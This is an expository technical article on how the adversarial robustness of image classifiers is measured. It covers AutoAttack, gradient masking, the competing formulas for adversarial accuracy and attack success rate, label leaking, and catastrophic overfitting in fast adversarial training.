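2. APGD-T uses the same procedure with a different loss. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
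3. FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to a chosen wrong class, and it also tries nine classes. An input fails if that perturbation fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

Croce and Hein tested a version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network that classified 8,714 of the 10,000 clean images correctly. APGD-CE reduced this to 4,475, and the other three attacks removed another 71, for a final score of 44.04%. The best single attack gave 44.28%. Combining attacks lowers the score more when they succeed on different inputs. On another network, the lowest single-attack score was 31.19% and the combined score was 29.35%.

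The second loss is there because cross-entropy can leave an attack with no gradient to follow. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this by multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large number, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, where "logits" are the raw class scores:

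DLR = −(true class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 still gives −0.5, so the attack keeps a usable gradient. APGD-T uses a variant that replaces the highest other score with the target class's score.

The choice of loss mattered more than APGD's automatic step size in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the models kept an average accuracy of 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With the DLR loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%.

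### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attack, so the attack fails even though harmful perturbations exist. A masked model's single-attack score can be close to its clean accuracy while its worst-case score is near zero. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.52% that scored 89.48% under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-T. Another network, with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, scored 79.67% under APGD-CE and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Its gradients had vanished for almost every colour value, and dividing its class scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

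Sanyal and colleagues' results show signs of masking. They trained a network on clean images, with an added term that simplifies its internal representations, and reached a clean accuracy of 95.4% on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the network scored 78.5% under 20 steps of PGD but only 56.8% on perturbations made on an ordinary network. At 20/255, the scores were 76.6% under PGD and 20.6% on the transferred perturbations. An attack that can use the model's own gradients should do more damage than one that cannot, and Croce and colleagues treat the reverse as a warning that a score may be too high. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* presents the 78.5% as evidence of robustness, but the lower figures are better estimates of the worst case.

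Boytsov and colleagues produced extreme masking with ordinary components. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the front network for at most one pass at a very low learning rate. The combined model scored 91% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 88% under PGD. The front network returned almost the same image it received, so they could skip it when computing gradients, and PGD then reduced accuracy to 0%. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 1%.

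They then made Square Attack fail too by choosing at random among three such models for each query, which makes it hard to tell whether a small change to the image has helped. In one version, they also adversarially trained the classifiers with a budget of 2/255. This ensemble scored 94.4% on clean images and 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks for randomised models, followed by Square Attack. Perturbations computed without the front networks reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. The tests used 500 images, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of more than 70 points.

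Masking alone can raise a score towards clean accuracy but not above it. The score exceeds clean accuracy only if the failed perturbations also correct more answers than they make wrong. Single-step adversarial training can produce both effects through catastrophic overfitting, in which a model scores well under FGSM but fails under PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends basic tests for failed attacks, such as checking that an iterated attack lowers accuracy more than a single-step one.

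### Current scores and stronger attacks

RobustBench excludes randomised models, models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, and models that run an optimisation procedure for each prediction, because no standard attack is reliable against them. Even for the models it accepts, AutoAttack's score is sometimes too high. The leaderboard therefore has a second column, "best known robust accuracy", which records the lowest score from any accepted evaluation. These are some of its current entries at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance:

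| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, the same design with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, network with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, highest-ranked network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |

Adding an operation called MeanSparse to an already trained network seemed to raise its AutoAttack score by more than 1.5 points. But when evaluators replaced the operation with a smoother approximation while computing gradients, APGD reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The network with a neural ODE block, which processes the image by solving a differential equation, scored lower when evaluators added perturbations made on the model it was based on. A newer attack reduced the CIFAR-100 leader's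 score by only 0.01 points.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger error in a type of defence that gives a model two outputs for every class. In a ten-class problem, the model has ten ordinary outputs and ten "dummy" ones. If "frog" is output 7, its dummy is output 17, and the defence reads either one as "frog". Training steers attacked images of frogs towards output 17. An attack that tries only to lower output 7 therefore tends to push the image into output 17, which the defence still reads as "frog".

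Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both outputs at once and adjusts the weight on each as it runs, so that the image has to move to a different real class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a leading defence of this type had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. In another test, a defended network's accuracy was 56.80% under AutoAttack and 35.60% after 100 steps of the new attack. A version that also aimed at specific wrong classes lowered it to 26.42% in 1,000 steps.

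## Counting broken and corrected predictions

Accuracy can change by only a few points even when an attack has changed hundreds of answers, because corrected mistakes offset new ones. To separate them, an evaluator compares the model's answer on each clean input with its answer on the perturbed copy and sorts the inputs into four groups:

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
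| Right before the attack | a: stays right | b: broken |
| Wrong before the attack | c: corrected | d: stays wrong |

The letters are counts that add up to n, and "right" means equal to the true label. An input in group d may keep the same wrong answer or switch to another wrong one. Three familiar figures follow from the counts:

clean accuracy = (a + b)/n

adversarial accuracy = (a + c)/n

attack success rate = b/(a + b)

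Adversarial accuracy here is the single-attack score. Subtracting clean accuracy from it leaves only b and c:

adversarial accuracy − clean accuracy = (c − b)/n

The score therefore exceeds clean accuracy exactly when the attack corrects more predictions than it breaks (c > b). In a worst-case score, c is always zero.

### A harmful attack with a rising score

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 inputs and gets these counts:

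| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 130 | 270 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy is 60% and adversarial accuracy is 64%. The attack broke 90 of the 600 correct predictions, a success rate of 15%, but it also corrected 130 mistakes, 40 more than it caused, so accuracy rose by four percentage points. A significance test can assess whether chance could explain the difference of 40. Some evaluators report clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy as a "robustness gap" on a scale from 0 to 1, and here that gap would be −0.04.

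The correction rate, c/(c + d), is the share of the model's original mistakes that the attack corrects. In this run it is 130/400, or 32.5%. The score rises if

clean error rate × correction rate > clean accuracy × attack success rate

In the example, the left side is 40% × 32.5% = 13% and the right side is 60% × 15% = 9%. For adversarial accuracy to exceed clean accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 1.5 times the success rate when clean accuracy is 60%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%, because the model then has few mistakes to correct. Accuracy can never rise by more than the clean error rate.

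Kurakin and colleagues reported an ImageNet network with 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM. If both scores cover the same images, the correction rate must have been very high, because FGSM corrected the predictions for at least 12.1% of all images, more than half of the 23.4% that the network had misclassified. If FGSM also broke some correct predictions, it must have corrected even more.

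### Three formulas for adversarial accuracy

Papers and software libraries use "adversarial accuracy" and "robust accuracy" for three different fractions, which give 64%, 51% and 85% on these 1,000 inputs.

The 64% comes from scoring every perturbed input. SecML-Torch, a library for testing models against attacks, does the same in *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification*, dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of inputs. To combine several attacks, the library takes each input's lowest score across them. It includes the clean inputs only if the evaluator supplies them as if they were another attack, so even the combined score can exceed clean accuracy.

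AutoAttack attacks only the inputs that the model initially gets right, then divides the number still correct after the attack by the total number of inputs, n, which gives a/n = 510/1,000 = 51%.

Hugging Face's *eval log* gives an example of this rule on CIFAR-10. The model's initial accuracy was 93.27%, and the first attack ran in 37 batches of 256 images. That is enough for the 9,327 test images the model classified correctly, while all 10,000 would have needed 40 batches.

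The copy of AutoAttack's code on Hugging Face also returns a full set of images, using the original for any image it never attacked or failed to break. Scoring all 1,000 returned images would still give 51%, because the 400 images that the model initially misclassified are returned unchanged. The 64% is possible only if the attack perturbs those images too.

The 85% is the share of initially correct predictions that stay correct after the attack, a/(a + b) = 510/600. Holistic AI's *Metrics* gives this formula for "adversarial accuracy", although it also describes the measure as a model's ability to classify perturbed inputs correctly, which sounds more like the 64%. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* contains the corresponding function, with a four-input example in which two predictions stay correct, one becomes wrong and one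 becomes correct. Accuracy is 75% both before and after the attack, but the function returns 66.7% because it ignores the corrected prediction. If the user supplies no true labels, the function returns the share of unchanged predictions, which is 50% here.

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of another evaluation library, calls performance under attack "robust" when it covers all samples and "adversarial" when it covers only those the model initially got right. In the example, robust accuracy is 64% and adversarial accuracy is 85%. HEART suggests that subtracting either one from clean accuracy indicates how well a model withstands an attack, but only robust accuracy covers the same samples as clean accuracy. Subtracting adversarial accuracy gives 60% − 85% = −25 points, even though the attack broke 90 predictions.

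Accuracy measured only on initially correct inputs, such as the 85%, can exceed clean accuracy even when the attack corrects no predictions, because clean accuracy is measured on all inputs. This happens whenever the attack success rate is lower than the clean error rate. Suppose a model has 60% clean accuracy, and an attack breaks 39% of its correct predictions and corrects none of its mistakes. The model's accuracy under attack is then 61% on the initially correct inputs, but only 36.6% on all inputs.

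Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both denominators in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. For AutoAttack, they divided the number of predictions that stayed correct by the size of the whole test set. For transfer attacks, they divided it by the number of inputs that the target network classified correctly before the attack. A DenseNet-121 network trained with their method scored 94.65% in one transfer test, and the paper lists a clean accuracy of 82.49% for this architecture and method. If both figures describe the same network, its predictions stayed correct on about 78.1% of the whole test set, which is below its clean accuracy.

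### Competing definitions of attack success

The usual attack success rate, b/(a + b), is the share of correct predictions that the attack breaks. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar target recognition, gives this formula and calls it the "fooling rate". It then averages the rates for each class, which can change the figure. Suppose 500 of the 600 correct predictions in the example are in one class, where the attack breaks 50, and 100 are in another, where it breaks 40. The class rates are 10% and 40%, so their average is 25%, compared with 15% for all 600 together.

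*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used the same b/(a + b) formula for models that answer questions about videos with sound. Its strongest attack altered only the audio and had a success rate of 96.03% on one set of multiple-choice questions, so fewer than 4% of the initially correct answers stayed correct. The success rate leaves out the questions that the model initially got wrong, and even a very damaging attack can correct some of those. An attack that reduced a model to random guessing among four options, for example, would break about three quarters of the correct answers and correct about a quarter of the wrong ones.

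*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that recognise wireless devices by small imperfections in their signals. It defines an attack's success rate as the number of wrong predictions after the attack divided by the number of test signals. This is (b + d)/n, or 36% in the example, and it includes as successes the 270 predictions that were wrong both before and after the attack.

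By this definition, an attack that changed no predictions would have a success rate of 40% in the example, because the model starts with 400 mistakes. The actual attack breaks 90 correct predictions, yet its success rate is below 40%. The problem is small when clean accuracy is high, but Ma and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the system was only 61% accurate before the attack. With their formula, an attack that changed none of that system's predictions would have a success rate of 39%.

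SecML-Torch also computes its untargeted success rate over all inputs, as 1 minus the accuracy after the attack. Targeted attacks try to make the model output one chosen class, and both SecML-Torch and Ma and colleagues count every prediction of that class as a success. Unless the evaluator first removes inputs that already belong to the target class, a perfect classifier with ten equally common classes would have a success rate of 10% before any attack.

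Applied to the 1,000 inputs, the formulas give:

| Formula | Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| (a + c)/n | 64% | accuracy in SecML-Torch; "robust" accuracy in HEART |
| a/n | 51% | AutoAttack's code; accuracy under AutoAttack in Wei and colleagues |
| a/(a + b) | 85% | "adversarial accuracy" in Holistic AI and HEART; transfer accuracy in Wei and colleagues |
| b/(a + b) | 15% | success rate in Hussain and colleagues and Wei and colleagues; fooling rate in *SAIPAS*, before averaging |
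| (b + d)/n | 36% | success rate in Ma and colleagues and, for untargeted attacks, SecML-Torch |

### Converting between accuracy and attack success rate

Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correct predictions that survive gives:

clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = (a + b)/n × a/(a + b) = a/n

In the example, this is 60% × 85% = 51%. It equals adversarial accuracy only if c is zero or the evaluator does not count corrected predictions. For a score that covers every perturbed input, the full formula has a second term:

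adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) + clean error rate × correction rate

The second term is 40% × 32.5% = 13%, which brings the total to 64%.

Wei and colleagues rearranged the shorter formula to compute the attack success rate as 1 − (adversarial accuracy ÷ clean accuracy). This formula is valid for their AutoAttack results, which leave out corrected predictions. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 78.87% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.37%, so the attack success rate was 20.92%.

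If an evaluator used the 64% from the example instead, the formula would give a success rate of 1 − 64/60, or −6.7%, which is obviously wrong. If the attack had corrected only 60 mistakes, adversarial accuracy would be 57% and the formula would give 5%, which looks plausible but is a third of the true rate.

Even when the conversion is valid, adversarial accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. Two of Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 70.47% and 70.15% under AutoAttack, but the first also had the higher attack success rate, 14.78% compared with 14.35%. The first network had more correct predictions before the attack, so it still had more afterwards despite losing a larger share of them.

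Clean accuracy and a score that covers every perturbed input are not enough to determine the attack success rate, but they do limit it:

lowest possible b/n = clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy, or 0 if that is negative

highest possible b/n = the smaller of clean accuracy and 1 − adversarial accuracy

Dividing these limits by clean accuracy gives the range of possible success rates for the attack. With clean accuracy of 60% and adversarial accuracy of 64%, the attack could have broken between 0 and 360 of the 600 correct predictions, a success rate of 0% to 60%. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD, the range is 47.5% to 62.1%. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by publishing all four counts.

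### Splitting adversarial risk

Theoretical work usually deals with errors instead of accuracies. Adversarial risk, or robust error, is the probability that the model is wrong on at least one allowed version of an input. On a test set, this is 1 minus the worst-case score. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

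robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error rate on clean inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across a decision boundary. If the attack in the example had found every such input, natural error would be 40%, boundary error 9% and robust error 49%, leaving a worst-case score of 51%. A real attack may miss some, so b/n is a lower bound on boundary error.

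Zhang and colleagues illustrated the two parts with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true class alternates in stripes of width ε, so every input is within reach of the opposite class. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can change its answer on every input, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer. Its natural error and robust error are both 50%. Its attack success rate is therefore 0%, even though it is no better than a coin toss. (The example scores perturbed inputs against their original labels, although crossing into another stripe changes the true class.)

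Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, went a step further and wrote boundary error as a product:

adversarial risk = natural risk + (1 − natural risk) × adversarial risk on correctly classified inputs

With the figures from the example, this is 40% + 60% × 15% = 49%. The last factor is the worst-case version of the attack success rate. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the shorter conversion formula:

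1 − adversarial risk = (1 − natural risk) × (1 − adversarial risk on correctly classified inputs)

The formula is therefore exact for the worst-case score, and corrected predictions make it fail only for single-attack scores.

*Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, groups inputs in a similar way. Following an earlier method called MART, it separates correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones. It then calls a correctly classified input a "boundary sample" if the model misclassifies a perturbed copy of it. If the attack in the example produced the perturbed copies, there would be 510 non-boundary samples, 90 boundary samples and 400 misclassified samples. The misclassified group would include both the predictions that the attack corrects and those that stay wrong.

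Adversarial risk does not distinguish them either, because an initially wrong input counts as an error whether or not a perturbation could correct it. Tao and colleagues conclude that training a model to minimise adversarial risk may do too little to stop perturbations from correcting its mistakes. They also define stability risk, which is the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right:

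stability risk = (1 − natural risk) × adversarial risk on correctly classified inputs + natural risk × stability risk on misclassified inputs

Suppose 70 of the 270 predictions that stay wrong in the example switch to a different wrong class. The attack then changes 200 of the 400 initially wrong answers, or 50%. If no other perturbation could change more answers, stability risk would be 60% × 15% + 40% × 50% = 29%. The attack changes 290 answers in total, but accuracy changes by only four points.

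## Single-step adversarial training that makes attacked inputs easier

A network trained on FGSM images can classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The attack then corrects more predictions than it breaks, even though every perturbation is in the direction that should raise the loss. Researchers have described two effects that cause this. In label leaking, an attack built from the true label adds information about that label to the image, and the network has learned to use it. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls towards zero partway through training while accuracy under FGSM rises.

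### Label leaking on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking while training Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet. Each training step used 32 images, and an attack on the current network perturbed 16 of them. The budget varied at random from image to image, up to ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because training with one fixed budget made a network robust only at that budget. One network trained on FGSM images. Another trained on images from a single-step attack that aims at the least likely class:

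x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. FGSM adds the sign of the gradient to raise the loss for the true label. This attack subtracts it to lower the loss for a class that is almost certainly wrong, so the true label never enters the calculation. Kurakin and colleagues tested each network with the attack from its own training:

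| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM raised accuracy at every budget, while the attack that ignores the true label lowered it at every budget. The two networks were almost equally good on clean images, so the FGSM-trained one had no general advantage. Kurakin and colleagues' explanation runs as follows:

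1. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the true label. A different label would give a different gradient, so the pattern of pluses and minuses that FGSM adds to the image depends on the label.
2. The pattern is simple and predictable, because it comes from a single gradient.
3. During training, the network receives these images together with their true labels. It can lower its loss by recognising the pattern instead of the object.
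4. During testing, FGSM uses the true label again and adds the same kind of pattern to a new image. The network can then give the right answer even if it misclassified the clean image.

The excess also disappeared under iterated attacks, presumably because many small steps produce more varied patterns than one large step.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but misclassifies it after a corresponding attack that does not. This definition compares two perturbed copies of the image and ignores the clean one. Suppose a network correctly classifies a clean image of a frog, still classifies it as a frog after FGSM, but classifies it as a truck after a step towards the least likely class. The label has leaked, but this image cannot raise adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy, because the network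 was already right before the attack. The same result would occur if the label-free attack were simply stronger, so one leaked label is weak evidence that the network infers labels from perturbations.

By this definition, the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM in 2014 leaks labels on 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, the budget with the most leaks. Leaks can therefore account for at most 0.79 percentage points of its accuracy on attacked images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so this accuracy stayed below clean accuracy and nobody noticed the effect.

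Kurakin and colleagues advise against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. They suggest using the network's predicted class instead, although attacking the predicted label also has side effects. Training on images made this way barely improved accuracy under attack. After 90,000 training steps, the network scored 40.9% under FGSM at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training. Training with attack steps towards the least likely class gave 76.2%.

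Taking the true label out of the attack made the scores more believable, but it did not make the network robust. Under the basic iterative method at ε = 8, a network trained on single-step attacks targeting the least likely class scored 23.5%, slightly less than the 26.4% of an ordinary network.

### Leaking without true labels in training

Adversarial training can make attacked inputs easier to classify even when the training attack doesn't use true labels. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with steps towards the least likely class. It classified 92.3% of clean images correctly, 86.0% after FGSM at ε = 2, and 95.2% after FGSM at ε = 16. If the effect came from the network learning to read labels from perturbations that contain them, training without true labels in the attack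 should have prevented it.

The training attack did not use the true label, but FGSM still did during testing. Under the label-free attack at ε = 16, the network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy. A network can therefore score higher on FGSM inputs than on clean ones without having trained on FGSM, but an evaluator who followed Kurakin and colleagues' advice would still have avoided the inflated score.

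Na and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on how the gradient changes between the clean image and the FGSM image. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, so they computed the correlation between the two gradients. A negative correlation means that moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss.

Suppose the loss on an image starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 when each colour value has moved by 2, and falls to 0.3 by the time each has moved by 16. FGSM with ε = 2 raises the loss, but with ε = 16 it steps past the peak and leaves the image easier to classify than before. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it would turn back when the slope changed. The measured scores are consistent with this example. FGSM lowered accuracy at ε = 2 and raised it at ε = 16, while an iterated attack with ε = 4 cut it to 9.2%.

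The direct evidence for the explanation is weaker. In 20-layer networks, the average correlation over 128 images was only slightly negative, for ε between about 1 and 3, and it varied widely from image to image. The loss also has to fall below its starting value before a mistake can be corrected, and a negative correlation does not guarantee that. Na and colleagues offer the explanation as a possible reason. They also found that the gradients after FGSM and after a step towards the least likely class stay similar, which would explain why training on one attack changes the response to the other.

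Accuracy under attack no longer exceeded clean accuracy when training also included single-step perturbations computed on two separate, already trained networks. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 fell to 72.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.3%. Training can distort a network's own gradients until FGSM stops working, but it has no effect on the gradients of networks that are already trained. Robustness improved modestly, with accuracy under the iterated attack at ε = 4 rising from 9.2% to 21.1%.

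### The collapse during training

Catastrophic overfitting produces a larger excess. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. They left out the random start and weight decay, a standard restraint on the size of the parameters, so that the collapse would happen reliably. It came at the 23rd of 100 passes through the training data, which researchers call epochs. The table compares a network without the collapse and a collapsed one:

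| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collapsed | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| Collapsed | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

If the clean and FGSM scores cover the same images, FGSM corrected at least 97% of the collapsed network's mistakes on clean images (23.4 of 24.1 percentage points). But for almost every image, PGD found a perturbation within the same budget that makes the network misclassify it, so worst-case accuracy is at most 0.1%.

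The change is sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained the same kind of network with FGSM and saved its parameters every 100 training steps. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same 100 steps, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two attacks went from changing images in similar directions to changing them in unrelated directions. Images that the network had classified by the narrowest margins tended to fail first. Accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86%, so even that multi-step attack did not reveal the collapse.

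In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted broken and corrected predictions on the training images. Their five categories match the four groups in the earlier table of counts, except that they split the predictions that stay wrong by whether the wrong answer changes. After the collapse, FGSM broke few correct predictions and corrected most of the wrong ones. They call this "label flipping".

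### The random-label test

He and colleagues devised a test of whether the collapsed network takes its answer from the image or from the perturbation. They gave each image a random label and used that label in FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_random))

They then measured how often the network's prediction matched the random label. Suppose the image shows a frog and the random label is "ship". FGSM changes the image to raise the loss for "ship", which should make the network less likely to predict it. With ten classes, a network that ignored the perturbation would match the random label 10% of the time. If FGSM works as intended, the network would match it less often than that.

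After the collapse, the predictions of the network trained at 16/255 matched the random label more than 90% of the time. The network classified the frog as a "ship" because FGSM had tried to move it away from "ship". At 8/255, predictions matched the random label at most about 40% of the time. These figures are for training images, but He and colleagues saw similar results on test images.

They also attacked one image with each of the ten labels, gradually increasing the step size. Small steps made the chosen class less likely, as an attack should, but steps close to the full training budget made it more likely. This resembles the rise and fall in Na and colleagues' explanation. But a curved loss surface alone would not predict that the network classifies a frog as whichever class the evaluator picks, so the test is much better evidence that the network predicts the label from the perturbation.

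At the standard budget of 8/255, the trace of the label is weaker. When the label in the perturbation contradicted the image, fewer than half of the predictions matched that label. Accuracy was 99.3% under ordinary FGSM, where the perturbation carries the true label and therefore supports the same answer as the image.

Some researchers have concluded that FGSM perturbations become meaningless after the collapse. Pan similarly writes that the network then trains on what are in effect clean images. The scores reported by He et al. are hard to reconcile with this, because a perturbation with no effect would leave accuracy near 75.9%. Training on clean images should also produce high clean accuracy, but collapsed networks trained with larger budgets often have very low clean accuracy. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Pan studied the steps around the collapse, while agreement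 with random labels grew gradually as training continued.

### Pruning one channel

He and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that detects the label. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 channels, each of which responds to one kind of local pattern in the image. After the collapse, a few channels varied far more than the rest from image to image, and many hardly varied. He and colleagues removed the channel with the highest variance and tested the network again.

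Removing the channel cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed clean accuracy. The paper's text reports that clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, from 75.9% to 76.3%, while its table reports a fall of 0.4 points. The table's signs are unreliable, because the same row lists a 2.2-point fall in accuracy under PGD, which is impossible from a starting value of 0.1%. In the network that had not collapsed, removing the highest-variance channel lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points.

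The separation was less clear in a wider network whose first layer has only 16 channels. Removing one of them lowered accuracy under FGSM by 92.4 points, to 7.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that high-variance channels can carry information about the object. Removing channels selected by how much an attack changes their output lowered clean accuracy less.

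Pruning the channel also helps only temporarily. When He and colleagues set its parameters to zero and resumed training, the network recovered some accuracy under PGD for several epochs and then collapsed again.

### Abnormal adversarial examples

Signs of the problem appear in individual images before the collapse. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call a perturbed training image abnormal if the attack lowers its loss:

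L(θ, x + r + δ, y) < L(θ, x + r, y)

Here r is a random starting perturbation and δ is the single gradient step that follows it. Suppose that, on a picture of a frog, a network gives "frog" a probability of 30% after the random start and 74% after the gradient step. The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.30, so the example is abnormal.

An attack can produce an abnormal example without correcting a prediction. If it raises the probability of the true label, "frog", from 80% to 95%, the loss falls, but the prediction was already correct. An attack can also correct a prediction while raising the loss, as in the earlier example with frog, truck and ship.

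Lin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with RS-FGSM, a version of FGSM that starts from a random point. A few abnormal examples appeared early in training. Their number grew 19-fold in the ninth epoch, when the collapse began, and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the tenth. During the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 training steps, while the count of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

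Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them. To test this, they trained without the abnormal examples. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so training on these examples speeds up the collapse but is not its only cause.

In a related experiment, Gui and colleagues perturbed only the images that the network misclassified before the attack and trained on clean copies of the others. Training became unstable and robustness fell. Perturbing only the correctly classified images made training steadier, which suggests that the misclassified images help cause the instability, but the network ended up less robust than when they perturbed every image.

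To examine why training fails to undo the damage, Pan compared the network's current parameters with a slow running average, which keeps 99.95% of its old value after each step and takes 0.05% from the new parameters. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD. Training changes the parameters only to lower the loss, so such small differences in loss do little to move the parameters back.

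### Adding random noise to a collapsed network

Collapsed networks often have high clean accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues argue that developers could exploit this instead of preventing the collapse. Their method adds random noise to every image at test time. They reason that the perturbations that fool a collapsed network act through a few sensitive channels and depend on a precise pattern, which noise disrupts while leaving the image recognizable. The noise lowered one collapsed network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 89.81% to 89.64%, and an ordinary network's from 94.40% to 80.63%.

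Zhao and colleagues compared collapsed networks with networks that they had trained without a collapse. All of the results below include noise of up to 16/255 per colour value, and the attacks had a budget of 16/255:

| Training budget | Network | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | Collapsed | 88.91% | 38.63% | 19.45% |
| 10/255 | Stable | 76.73% | 28.61% | 20.07% |
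| 12/255 | Collapsed | 89.39% | 51.25% | 31.62% |
| 12/255 | Stable | 72.60% | 31.42% | 22.08% |
| 16/255 | Collapsed | 88.45% | 58.48% | 43.53% |
| 16/255 | Stable | 64.08% | 36.83% | 27.37% |

The collapsed networks look better than the stable ones in every column except AutoAttack at the smallest training budget. But their scores are 15 to 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a much wider gap than for the stable networks. PGD evidently missed many harmful perturbations. AutoAttack may have missed some too, since its standard version is designed for models that always give the same output for the same input.

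A fair test needs an attacker who knows about the noise. Such an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws:

g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(θ, x′ + rₖ, y)

Here r₁ to r_K are K separate samples of the noise. Following g instead of a single gradient tends to produce perturbations that work under most samples, so their effect no longer depends on a pattern that noise can disrupt. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments do not include this attack. Without noise, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of collapsed networks trained with RS-FGSM to 0.00%, so harmful perturbations do exist. It is not known whether enough of them still work with noise, and until someone runs the averaged attack, the scores in the table are only loose upper bounds.

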